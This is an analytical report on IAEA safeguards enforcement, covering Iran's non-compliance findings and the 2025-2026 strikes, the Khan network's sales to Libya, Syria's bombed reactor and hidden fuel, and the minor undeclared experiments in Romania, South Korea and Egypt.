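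### The finding of 12 June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time in twenty years, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), bases this finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over the undeclared material and places. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, which meets the lower threshold for referral.

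The IAEA's Board of Governors demanded that Iran explain the particles found at two places, say where the missing material or equipment was, and grant access. But it put off reporting the case to the UN Security Council. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said they hoped Iran would take this "final opportunity" to cooperate.

The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, before the strikes, over old, undeclared uranium. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates this finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into bombed sites, but the resolutions contradict that account. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), adopted on 10 June 2026, the Board only "recalls" the finding of a year earlier and regrets that Iran has not remedied the breach. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors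 after the strikes is a further dispute.

Iran responded on the day of the vote by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location" and better centrifuges for Fordow. In a letter, it named the new site as the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant and offered to show inspectors the design there. The inspectors' last opportunity to see it was a visit planned for the next day, 13 June, which they canceled because Israel began bombing Iran that day.

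### Two wars and the return of sanctions

The United States joined the attack on 21 June 2025. The strikes hit seven facilities containing nuclear material and, judging by satellite images the IAEA examined, significantly damaged all three working enrichment plants. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

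In September Grossi and Iranian Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, including at the bombed sites. The agreement broke down over the dispute about sanctions. On 28 August the three European parties to the 2015 deal had triggered its "snapback" clause, which brings back the old UN sanctions unless the Security Council votes within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member can veto a resolution to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

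The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records that only 4 of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, with 9 against, so no veto was needed to restore them. A Russian and Chinese proposal to allow more time also failed, and the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. Russia, China and Iran maintain that the Europeans had no right to use the snapback clause because the Europeans had broken the deal and skipped its dispute procedure. Most of the Council rejected a US attempt to trigger snapback in 2020 because the United States had left the deal. The Europeans had better standing because they had not left, but the sanctions will be harder to enforce because Russia and China consider them void.

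On 20 November 2025 the Board demanded full information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. Iran wrote in a letter of 2 February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while it was under threat of further attack. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. According to The Standard's *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' $20mn reward for nuclear info* (2026), the strikes that opened the war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later ones hit nuclear sites. The IAEA then stopped almost all its remaining work in the country. The heaviest fighting eased in April, but there was still no peace agreement by mid-November.

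### Reporting Iran to the Security Council

The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. The sponsors presented the report as an overdue formality. In a joint statement published by the UK government, they listed five meetings, from June 2025 to June 2026, at which the Board had put off the report that the Statute requires. Russia, China and Iran replied that the decision lacked a legal basis and politicized a technical matter.

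The Council is unlikely to do much, since Russia and China can veto any new measure and the earlier sanctions are already back. Within months of the Board's first report on Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and it then imposed sanctions. Russia and China let those resolutions pass.

### Do inspections guide the bombers?

Iran has several arguments for keeping inspectors out. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Iran also argues that its safeguards agreement was never meant for wartime. In December 2025, the state-run newspaper Iran Daily reported that during the 1970 negotiations Australia asked whether one of the articles covered war, and the agency's representative replied that officially it did not.

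Iran's strongest argument is that inspections could help its enemies choose targets. Inspectors would pass the information they collect to the Board, where the United States has a seat. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for strikes, and that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. In November 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and staff. Iran said this could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi promised to protect confidential information.

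The United States, Britain, France and Germany responded in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). They acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections but said that, according to the IAEA, no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors out. They added that safeguards "cannot be suspended under any circumstances". Grossi has likewise said that inspectors need no new rules to visit bombed sites.

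The four governments have the better legal case. Iran's agreement does not let it suspend inspections on its own, and Iran has not used its right to withdraw from the NPT. But the governments did not answer the complaint about targeting, and one of them had been bombing those sites.

Iran has not shown that attackers used inspection data in 2025 or 2026. The timing of the strikes is weak evidence, and the locations of Natanz, Fordow and the older Isfahan plants had been public for years. Iran has more reason to worry about its uranium, because a report to the Board on where it now keeps the material could help an attacker target it. This risk does not excuse Iran's earlier conduct. Before June 2025, inspectors were at Iranian sites almost every day, and Iran still did not explain the particles found at Varamin and Turquzabad.

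### What nobody has verified

Grossi's latest report, sent to member states on 13 November 2026, gives the IAEA's estimate of the enriched uranium Iran had when the strikes of June 2025 began: 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60% and 8,599.6 kg at lower levels. No inspector has measured this uranium since. The 440.9 kg contains up to about 265 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

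In March 2026 Araghchi said the enriched uranium was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no plan to recover it. According to the Greek newspaper Proto Thema, Grossi said in June that his general impression was that the highly enriched stock was still near Isfahan, where it had been before the strikes. Both may be right, but Araghchi speaks for the state under inspection, and Grossi was giving only an impression.

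The new Isfahan plant is harder still to assess. Grossi reported that the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran could have put there, because it lost the ability to monitor the workshops in 2021. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of repairs at the bombed sites, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. This is good evidence about the known plants, but it cannot rule out work at a site that inspectors have never located.

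Inspectors still visit the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on Russian fuel. The Business Times counts two visits there in the three months before the report. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* counts only one visit anywhere in Iran since June 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the Arms Control Association's account of periodic visits to undamaged sites.

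Grossi said that the IAEA "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared nuclear material. Without access, inspectors cannot confirm that all the material is still there, but this is not evidence that Iran has diverted any. This gap in verification is still serious because inspectors would normally check highly enriched uranium often, and in June 2025 the Board noted that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was producing it.

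Grossi has proposed that inspectors return in gradual steps. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in mid-November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. If some of the 440.9 kg is missing when they get there, they may struggle to tell whether Iran removed it or the bombing scattered it.

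## How did Libya and Syria hide programs bought from abroad?

Libya and Syria had too few engineers and factories to build a weapons program by themselves, so they bought one. Libya ordered centrifuges from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network and gave them up in December 2003 before enriching any uranium. Syria built a reactor, apparently with North Korean help, and Israel bombed it in September 2007. The fuel made for that reactor stayed hidden until the summer of 2026.

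### The Khan network

Khan, a metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and supplier names home to Pakistan, where he ran the plant that enriched uranium for its bombs. He bought many of the parts from European companies, and from the 1980s he used the same contacts to supply other countries. Iran was an early customer, and North Korea and Libya followed. In 1990 a middleman offered Khan's help to Iraq. Iraqi officials suspected a trap, according to papers Iraq handed over after Hussein Kamel's defection.

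By the late 1990s the network was offering Libya a complete enrichment plant. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled orders and payments. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, machined centrifuge parts, supervised by a Swiss engineer. A workshop in South Africa built the pipework that carries gas into and out of the centrifuges, and Turkish firms supplied motors and power supplies. Most of the goods went through Dubai, where middlemen could change the paperwork.

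Few of the people making these parts needed to know what they were for, and customs officers in any one country saw only metal tubes or electrical gear. The export reports the IAEA introduced in the 1990s did not help much. Malaysia had no Additional Protocol at the time and did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so it had no duty to tell the agency what its workshops were shipping.

Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without his government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him almost at once. Khan later retracted the confession. It is hard to see how centrifuges could have left a guarded military program for years without some officers noticing.

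### What Libya got for its money

Libya ratified the NPT in 1975, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1980. Inspectors visited its Soviet-supplied research reactor at Tajura, near Tripoli. In the 1980s Libyan scientists irradiated undeclared uranium there and separated a tiny amount of plutonium without inspectors noticing.

Libyan officials later told the IAEA that they had decided in July 1995 to revive the program and concentrate on centrifuges. In 1997 the network delivered 20 assembled machines of Khan's older type and most of the parts for another 200. In September 2000 it sent two samples of a better model with a steel rotor, the tube that spins the gas, and Libya eventually ordered 10,000 of them. One such machine can perform about 5 SWU a year. At roughly 200 SWU for a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, the full order would have given Libya:

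*10,000 machines × 5 SWU ÷ 200 SWU per kg = 250 kg a year*

That is about nine significant quantities a year. But Libya never came close to running such a plant. It tested a single centrifuge in October 2000 and had finished a cascade of nine by April 2002, but put no uranium into it. It then dismantled and moved its equipment for fear of discovery. Parts for the better model began arriving in bulk at the end of 2002, but without the rotors, the hardest part to make.

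The network also sold Libya uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges spin as a gas. The largest cylinder held about 1.7 tonnes, roughly two-thirds of it uranium by weight. Even if that uranium was enriched to 1%, slightly above the natural level, it contained less than 12 kg of U-235, which was enough for testing centrifuges but not for a bomb.

In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya received drawings and instructions for a nuclear weapon, based on a design that China had tested in the 1960s. Libyan officials said they had nobody who could evaluate the documents and had done nothing with them. That may be true, since they had got little else working. The sale is alarming mainly because the seller had put a tested bomb design on the market and could copy it for anyone.

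Estimates of what Libya paid start at around $100 million. Iraq had spent at least ten times as much and trained thousands of people, and its engineers could repair and improve what they bought. Libya had crates of parts and relied on the network to deliver more.

### The BBC China

Libyan envoys approached British intelligence in March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, and offered to discuss their unconventional weapons. The talks went on in secret for months while Libya kept receiving centrifuge parts.

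American and British intelligence were watching the network by then. In early October 2003 they learned that a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. At their request the owner diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers. They missed another container, which reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans reported it themselves.

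Later that October, Libya let American and British experts in for a first visit. A second team came in December and saw much more of the centrifuge program. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Mohamed ElBaradei flew to Tripoli with IAEA inspectors before the end of the month, and in January American planes carried the weapon design and the most sensitive equipment to the United States.

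On 10 March 2004 the IAEA's Board found Libya in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Board also praised Libya for coming forward. Libya signed an Additional Protocol the same day.

### Why did Gaddafi give it up?

The Bush administration credited the Iraq war with Libya's decision to give up its weapons program, and the timing lends that view some support. Muammar Gaddafi's envoys made contact as American troops were massing in Kuwait, and he announced the decision six days after soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. Gaddafi had a secret weapons program and a long record of supporting terrorism, so he had reason to fear that he would be the next target.

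Martin Indyk, who had taken part in secret talks with Libya under President Bill Clinton, objected in 2004 that Libyan envoys had been ready to give up their unconventional weapons in 1999, before the war. The Clinton administration wanted Libya to settle first with the families of the victims of the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The offer shows that Gaddafi wanted better relations well before 2003. It is weaker evidence that he meant to stop seeking a bomb, because the talks were mainly about chemical weapons and Libya placed its order for thousands of centrifuges afterwards.

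Sanctions best explain why Qaddafi wanted a deal at all. They kept American oil companies out of Libya and deprived its oil industry of equipment. The UN suspended its sanctions in 1999, when Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects, and lifted them in September 2003, after Libya agreed to pay compensation, but the American sanctions remained. Flynt Leverett, who had worked on the Middle East in Bush's White House, argued that Libya disarmed because Washington had finally offered to lift the American sanctions in return.

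Gaddafi's talks were already seven months old when the *BBC China* was seized in October. He had kept buying centrifuges while he negotiated, and after the seizure he could no longer do both. For this reason, Robert Joseph, who negotiated for the White House, gave the seizure much of the credit for the outcome of the talks.

These explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Sanctions had given Gaddafi a motive to disarm since the 1990s, and the war probably made it urgent. The seizure best explains why he gave up the centrifuges along with the chemical weapons. With only nine connected centrifuges, the nuclear program was also much easier to trade away than a working one would have been. Gaddafi, whom rebels killed in 2011 after a NATO air campaign, left no account that would settle why he did it.

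### A reactor near the Euphrates

Syria had been in the NPT since 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its one declared reactor, a very small one in Damascus used for research. On 6 September 2007 Israeli jets destroyed a large square building at al-Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Syria said it had been a disused military building. Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until March 2018.

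The IAEA (2010) reported that satellite images showed large-scale work at the site by the end of October 2007. Syria bulldozed the ruins and put up a new building on top. According to the IAEA's chronology, the United States gave the agency its evidence only on 24 April 2008, more than seven months after the strike. An inspection before the strike might have caught Syria with a nearly finished reactor, but Israel and the United States waited until afterwards, which left inspectors with a site that Syria had already cleared.

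The American evidence included photographs taken inside the building during construction, which showed a gas-cooled reactor with graphite to slow the neutrons, the kind North Korea runs at Yongbyon. Another photograph showed a senior official from Yongbyon's fuel plant standing next to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. The similarity between the reactors would prove little alone, because the design was originally British. Together with the photograph of the official, it makes a strong case for North Korean help, but it does not show how much of the work North Koreans did. By 2011 the IAEA also had information pointing to North Korean assistance (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*).

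### One visit and a handful of dust

The IAEA asked to see the bombed site and three other places that governments had linked to it. Syria agreed to one visit, to the bombed site. Inspectors took environmental samples there on 23 June 2008, but Syria refused them the building's plans and any debris or equipment from it (IAEA, 2010).

Although demolition crews had cleared the site, the samples contained a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium, of a type not included in Syria's declared inventory. Syria said the particles had come from the Israeli missiles. The IAEA thought this unlikely. One good reason to doubt it is that munitions makers use depleted uranium, the waste from enrichment, which has less U-235 than the natural uranium in the samples.

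Syria's purchases also looked odd. It had bought pumping equipment and large quantities of graphite and barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at stopping radiation. Syria's atomic energy commission had bought the barite. Syria said all of these goods were for civilian, non-nuclear use, but the IAEA (2010) replied that they could also be used for a reactor, and that Syria's account of the barite did not match other information.

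Syria kept putting off inspectors' requests to return. The IAEA could have formally requested a special inspection, as it had in North Korea in 1993, but never did. Syria would probably have refused, but a refusal would have put the case before the Board sooner and on clearer grounds than a disagreement over dust samples.

### "Very likely"

In May 2011 Yukiya Amano, by then head of the IAEA, told the Board that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. He could offer no assessment of the three other places. In June the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council.

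The Board treated Syria's undeclared construction of the reactor, and its failure to hand over the design, as the breach. The reactor did not yet contain nuclear material, a situation the Board's 1992 rule on reporting new plants was meant to cover.

The Security Council discussed the case that July but took no action. Russia and China had voted against the referral, and Russia argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. That was reasonable as far as the building was concerned, but it didn't address the fuel, which a reactor close to completion needs and which nobody had found. American officials had admitted in 2008 that they could not identify a reprocessing plant either, and that they had only low confidence that Syria was working on a weapon.

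In February 2012, as Syria's conflict grew into a civil war, its government promised to send the IAEA a detailed answer later. It still hadn't done so by August 2023, when Rafael Grossi wrote to the Syrian foreign minister in another attempt to get one. The IAEA lists no Board reports on Syria between 2014 and 2023.

### New samples and a new government

Bashar al-Assad reopened the matter. Grossi met him in Damascus on 19 March 2024, and in June Syria let inspectors take samples at two of the three related places, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024). They sampled the third in October. It is unclear why Assad agreed after twelve years of silence. He may have thought there was nothing left to find there.

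There was. At one of the three, laboratories found many particles of processed natural uranium, some of which fitted the conversion of ore concentrate into uranium oxide, as Arms Control Today (2025) reported. This is a step on the way to reactor fuel. (Some later accounts, including Davenport (2026), in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, place the 2024 sampling at the bombed reactor. The IAEA's own reports place it at the related sites.)

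Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, before the results were ready. Grossi gave the results to the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus on 4 June 2025. Al-Sharaa promised full cooperation, and inspectors returned to the contaminated site the next day for more samples. In September, the IAEA reported that the new authorities said they had no information that could explain the particles. Grossi also asked for documents, access to the reactor site and conversations with people who had worked on the program.

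On 17 July 2026, Syria wrote to the IAEA about a site it had never declared and invited inspectors to check any nuclear material they might find there. American diplomacy had helped bring this about. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a secret US-brokered deal over a storage site that Israel had been watching closely. A second Axios article, *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026), called it "Site 99". Israeli officials said their air force had bombed the entrances in late 2024 to keep people out, according to Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026). The IAEA has not confirmed that this is the site Syria declared, though the descriptions are close.

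Grossi went there in August. According to the Associated Press's *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026), he said his team had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material, and found boxes scattered everywhere. He saw a large store of graphite elsewhere.

### Seventy-three tonnes of metal

On 1 September 2026 the IAEA told its member states that the material was about 73 tonnes of uranium metal. Some 55 tonnes were fuel rods, already sealed in their metal cladding, and the rest was scrap and waste. The first press reports, quoting American officials, had called the material yellowcake, the powder that mills make from uranium ore. Syria could have bought yellowcake as a raw material for many purposes, but clad metal rods are a finished product for a particular kind of reactor.

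Grossi's report, which Murphy (2026) quotes in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, settled most of what the agency had left open in 2011:

| Question | In 2011 | In September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The bombed building | "Very likely" a reactor | A gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor under construction |
| The fuel | Not found | About 55 tonnes of rods, made at an undeclared plant in Syria |
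| The three related places | No assessment | One for conversion or fuel-making, two for storing construction material; Syria also planned reprocessing at one of the two |

Excavation at Deir ez-Zor uncovered cooling structures that inspectors found consistent with a reactor. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency still described the building as "very likely" a reactor. But the agency also listed it among the facilities that Syria should have declared, which leaves little doubt that it was one.

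The amount of fuel is telling. Syria had roughly one full load for a reactor the size of Yongbyon's, ready or nearly ready when the bombs fell. At Albright's rate for Yongbyon fuel, that load would have yielded:

*55 tonnes × 0.3 kg ≈ 16 kg of plutonium*

This would be two significant quantities from the first load, if Syria had managed to reprocess it. The Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) lists the planned reprocessing among the IAEA's findings, but inspectors have not reported a finished reprocessing plant. Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at making weapons material, but cautioned that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged". His caution is justified because no weapon design has turned up. Still, Syria had no power lines or civilian research program that would explain a secret plutonium-producing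 reactor in the desert, and its government never claimed a peaceful purpose because it never admitted the reactor existed.

### Hidden for nearly nineteen years

The fuel stayed hidden for almost 19 years after the reactor was bombed. During that time the IAEA kept studying satellite pictures of the bombed site and other places of interest, and the civil war brought several foreign armies into the country. Natural uranium metal gives off very little radiation, and keeping it in a walled-up store takes no power and few staff, so satellite pictures show hardly any sign of it. Israel and the United States came to suspect a site, but apparently either too late to tell inspectors while Assad was in power or without enough confidence to do so.

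The Syrian case also shows the limits of bombing as a way to end a program. The raid stopped Syria from making plutonium, which inspections had not done. But it left the fuel and the plant that made it intact, and it gave Syria a reason to remove evidence from the one site outsiders knew about. Inspectors could account for the rest only after a new government came to power that had more to gain from disclosing the material than from hiding it.

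On 9 September 2026, the same day it reported Iran to the Security Council, the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia had proposed the resolution. Syria had by then filed the missing accounting reports and design information. AFP's *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (2026) notes that the resolution encourages Syria to continue the excavation, and the IAEA was still waiting for some sample results at the start of the month.

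Syria intends to keep the uranium and has spoken of a civilian nuclear program. The IAEA now monitors the storage site with cameras. Stricker and Sharawi (2026) argue in *Turning a Page on Syria’s Proliferation Past* that Syria has no technical need for the metal or the graphite. They have a point, because the rods suit a type of reactor that nobody would now choose for generating electricity. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026), the European Union urged Syria to bring an Additional Protocol into force without delay. A Protocol would also bind future governments, whereas Syria's present openness depends on the goodwill of the current one.

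## What did the undeclared experiments in Romania, South Korea and Egypt amount to?

Romania, South Korea and Egypt also worked with nuclear material they had not reported, but only in small experiments that produced far less than a bomb requires. Romania separated a little plutonium in 1985. South Korea did the same in 1982 and enriched a trace of uranium with lasers in 2000. Egypt left uranium, thorium and several facilities out of its declarations. The Board of Governors reported Romania to the Security Council for non-compliance. It did not report South Korea, which had done more than Romania, or Egypt.

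### Romania reports its former rulers

Romania ratified the NPT in 1970. According to FAS's *Romania Special Weapons*, the country's communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, pursued a covert weapons program, which ended after his overthrow in 1989. *Romania's nuclear negotiations* (Gheorghe, 2012) places the program in the late 1970s and 1980s. In the late 1980s the United States stopped supplying highly enriched uranium for a Romanian research reactor because it feared Romania might use the uranium for weapons.

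On 29 April 1992, Romania's new government told the IAEA that it had discovered undeclared reprocessing experiments and asked for a special inspection. Two months earlier, the IAEA's Board had said that such inspections should be rare. According to Hans Blix's letter in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992), inspectors confirmed that Romanian scientists had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in December 1985.

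Blix reported this to the Board as non-compliance in June. The Board thanked the Romanian government, said it was satisfied that Romania had corrected the problem, and sent the case to the Security Council "for information purposes". It did this through a summary by its chairman, without adopting a resolution.

### South Korea's lasers and plutonium

U-235 and U-238 atoms absorb slightly different colors of light. In laser enrichment, operators turn uranium metal into vapor and shine lasers tuned to a color that only U-235 absorbs on it. The light knocks electrons off the U-235 atoms, leaving them electrically charged so that charged plates can collect them.

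Scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a government laboratory in Daejeon, tried this in early 2000. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) records that they produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium from 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal, with an average enrichment of about 10% and a maximum of 77%. They had run at least ten related experiments since 1993, including tests of how uranium evaporates and which colors of light it absorbs.

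The metal came from a batch of about 154 kg that South Korea had made in the 1980s and never reported. Inspectors found 133 kg of it in 2004. They could not confirm how much South Korea had made, because it had dismantled the laboratories in 1994.

The plutonium experiment began earlier, in 1981, when scientists in Seoul put a small bundle of fuel pins containing 2.5 kg of depleted uranium into a research reactor for 82 days. In April and May 1982 they dissolved the bundle and tried to extract the plutonium. South Korea had told the IAEA that the bundle was going into the reactor, but its later reports were false. At the end of May 1982 it listed the bundle as still in the core, and in 1983 it reported discarding an unirradiated one.

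South Korea later estimated that the bundle had contained 0.7 grams of plutonium and that less than 40 milligrams had ended up in the solution it kept. The IAEA estimated that the plutonium was about 98% plutonium-239, purer than weapons-grade material usually is. But uranium that spends so little time in a reactor always yields very pure plutonium, so the purity is weak evidence that anyone wanted a bomb.

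### How much did South Korea volunteer?

South Korea itself disclosed the laser enrichment on 23 August 2004, when it made its first declaration under its Additional Protocol. The government said it had learned of the experiments only that June. According to POGO's *News Roundup* (2004), a digest by an American watchdog group, the institute's president, Chang In Soon, had personally authorized the laser experiment and said, "We have no ambition beyond science."

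In December 2002 and April 2003, South Korea turned down IAEA requests to visit the laser center. It was entitled to refuse, because the Protocol was not yet in force and the IAEA had asked for the visits as voluntary gestures of openness. In March 2004 South Korea let inspectors in but did not allow them to take samples, and it still maintained that the laser program used no nuclear material.

Inspectors uncovered South Korea's plutonium work through environmental sampling. In November 1997 they found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from the hot cells, the shielded chambers where the scientists had worked. Sampling such places was still new, so the IAEA treated the result cautiously. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not admit to separating any plutonium. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea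 acknowledged the experiment in March 2004.

Inspectors also prompted two later admissions by South Korea. Its August declaration had left out some of the work on uranium metal, which came to light only through the inspectors' checks. In October, after the IAEA asked about information it had found in open sources, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had tried a chemical enrichment method between 1979 and 1981. They had raised the U-235 content of a very small amount of uranium to 0.72%, barely above the natural level.

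Mohamed ElBaradei called South Korea's failures "a matter of serious concern", and the Board agreed in a chairman's conclusion on 26 November 2004 (IAEA, 2004). The Board added that the quantities were not significant, that there was no indication the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was cooperating actively. It did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report the case to the Security Council.

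### Egypt's unreported inventory

In 2004 the IAEA found publications suggesting that Egypt had nuclear material and facilities it had never reported. ElBaradei told the Board in February 2005 what inspectors had learned. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009), Egypt had failed to declare 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride (a compound used in making uranium metal), 3 kg of uranium metal, 9.5 kg of thorium compounds and some fuel rods enriched to 10%. It had also not given the IAEA the designs of two facilities when it should have.

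Between 1990 and 2003, Egyptian scientists irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in three undeclared laboratories. Irradiated uranium contains plutonium, and irradiated thorium contains uranium-233, which can also fuel a bomb. Egypt said its duty to report small quantities used in research had been unclear. Its scientists had published some of the work, which makes a hidden weapons program less likely. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that there was no sign of one. A diplomat in Vienna told The Independent that Egypt's work was "much less than the South Korean model and not so focused".

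ElBaradei called Egypt's repeated failures "a matter of concern", leaving out the word "serious". The Board again settled for a chairman's conclusion, and this time it did not ask for the report to be made public.

*The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (Goldschmidt, 2009) describes a one-page account of later findings in Egypt, from the IAEA's confidential annual safeguards report for 2008. After October 2006, Egypt's atomic energy authority searched the whole country and found more unreported material, including depleted uranium. In 2007 and 2008, samples from the nuclear center at Inshas contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Egypt suggested that the particles had arrived on contaminated containers for medical and industrial isotopes. The IAEA had not identified the particles' source, but it considered the issues from 2005 closed.

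### Measured against a bomb

The last column shows how many times each amount would fit into a significant quantity:

| Material | Amount | Significant quantity | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania: separated plutonium | 0.1 g | 8 kg | 80,000 |
| South Korea: plutonium in the fuel bundle | 0.7 g | 8 kg | About 11,000 |
| South Korea: U-235 in the laser product | 0.02 g | 75 kg in low-enriched uranium | About 3.7 million |
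| South Korea: natural uranium metal | 154 kg | 10 tons | 65 |
| Egypt: uranium in the tetrafluoride, if natural | About 50 kg | 10 tons | 200 |

None of this material brought any of the three states close to a bomb. The natural uranium looks largest by this measure, but turning it into bomb material would have required an enrichment plant or a reactor, and neither South Korea nor Egypt is known to have built either in secret.

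But the amount of material is a poor guide to intent. Romania's 100 milligrams apparently came out of a weapons program, while Egypt's much larger quantity of uranium seems to reflect poor bookkeeping and ordinary research. Scientists can also learn a technique from very little material. South Korean scientists showed that their lasers could separate uranium isotopes, though this fell far short of running a plant that does it by the kilogram.

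### Were these only careless scientists?

Egypt's atomic energy authority told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the power to control all nuclear material in the country. Goldschmidt accepted that this explained the reporting failures but not that it excused them, since the safeguards agreement binds the state, whichever laboratory fails to report. He also objected to calling the failures old and minor when the irradiation experiments had continued until 2003. He thought the number and duration of the failures justified a separate report to the Board, though he conceded that individually they probably would not have.

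It fits South Korea less well. About 14 scientists took part in the laser work, with the approval of the head of a government institute, and the IAEA found no sign that the military was involved. Scientific curiosity is a believable motive for such small experiments, but it does not explain the false reports about the fuel bundle or South Korea's failure to admit the plutonium work in 1999. The work was also politically awkward because, as the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* notes, both Koreas had promised in 1992 not to acquire enrichment or plutonium facilities.

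The description is wrong for Romania if FAS and Gheorghe are right about the weapons program. Blix's letter mentions only "laboratory-scale research studies" under the former regime, and the new government had good reason to blame its predecessor. Even so, the experiment fits what is known of Ceaușescu's ambitions better than it fits the idea that a few researchers acted on their own.

### What the Statute requires

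Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the Board must report a state to the Security Council once it finds non-compliance. The Statute sets no deadline for the report, and because it does not define non-compliance, the Board has some choice about whether to find it. Goldschmidt accepted that the Board may decline to make a finding if it thinks the circumstances do not warrant one. He still considered South Korea and Egypt clear cases of non-compliance, because both had failed for years to declare nuclear material and sensitive work. He headed the IAEA's safeguards department when it investigated both countries, so he knew the evidence well, though he was also defending his own department's work.

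ElBaradei reported that Iran and Libya were in "breach" of their "obligation to comply", but that South Korea and Egypt had "failed to report" in accordance with their obligations. This difference in wording has little legal weight. Failing to report what an agreement requires is a breach of it, and the Board found Libya in non-compliance on the basis of a report that did not use the term "non-compliance".

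### Did the Board spare its friends?

Goldschmidt thought politics played a dominant part in the South Korean decision. South Korea was taking part in the Six-Party Talks over North Korea's nuclear program, and a referral would have embarrassed it. He suspected that the Board then followed that precedent for Egypt, partly because it did not want to put Egypt in the same category as Iran.

Iran's violations also involved small amounts of material by the IAEA's standards, so their size does not explain why the Board treated Iran differently. Iran had tested centrifuges at Kalaye Electric with 1.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride. Its other undeclared experiments used about 400 kg each of two uranium compounds and 30 kg of uranium metal, much less metal than South Korea had made.

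But the timing counts against simple favoritism. When the Board chose not to find South Korea in non-compliance in November 2004, it had not yet made that finding against Iran either, although it had received a damning report on Iran a year earlier. Reporting South Korea then would have punished the lesser offender first. The unequal treatment began in September 2005, when the Board found Iran in non-compliance without revisiting the South Korean and Egyptian cases. Good relations also did not always protect a state, since the Board had reported Romania in 1992 even though its new government was cooperative.

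The countries also behaved differently. Iran had hidden more, for longer, and was building an enrichment plant for thousands of centrifuges. It had changed its story about Kalaye and resumed converting uranium. South Korea had obstructed inspectors too, but from August 2004 it gave them access to its staff, sites and equipment. The IAEA later concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use in 2007. Egypt cooperated but had no Additional Protocol, so the IAEA could vouch only for the material Egypt had declared.

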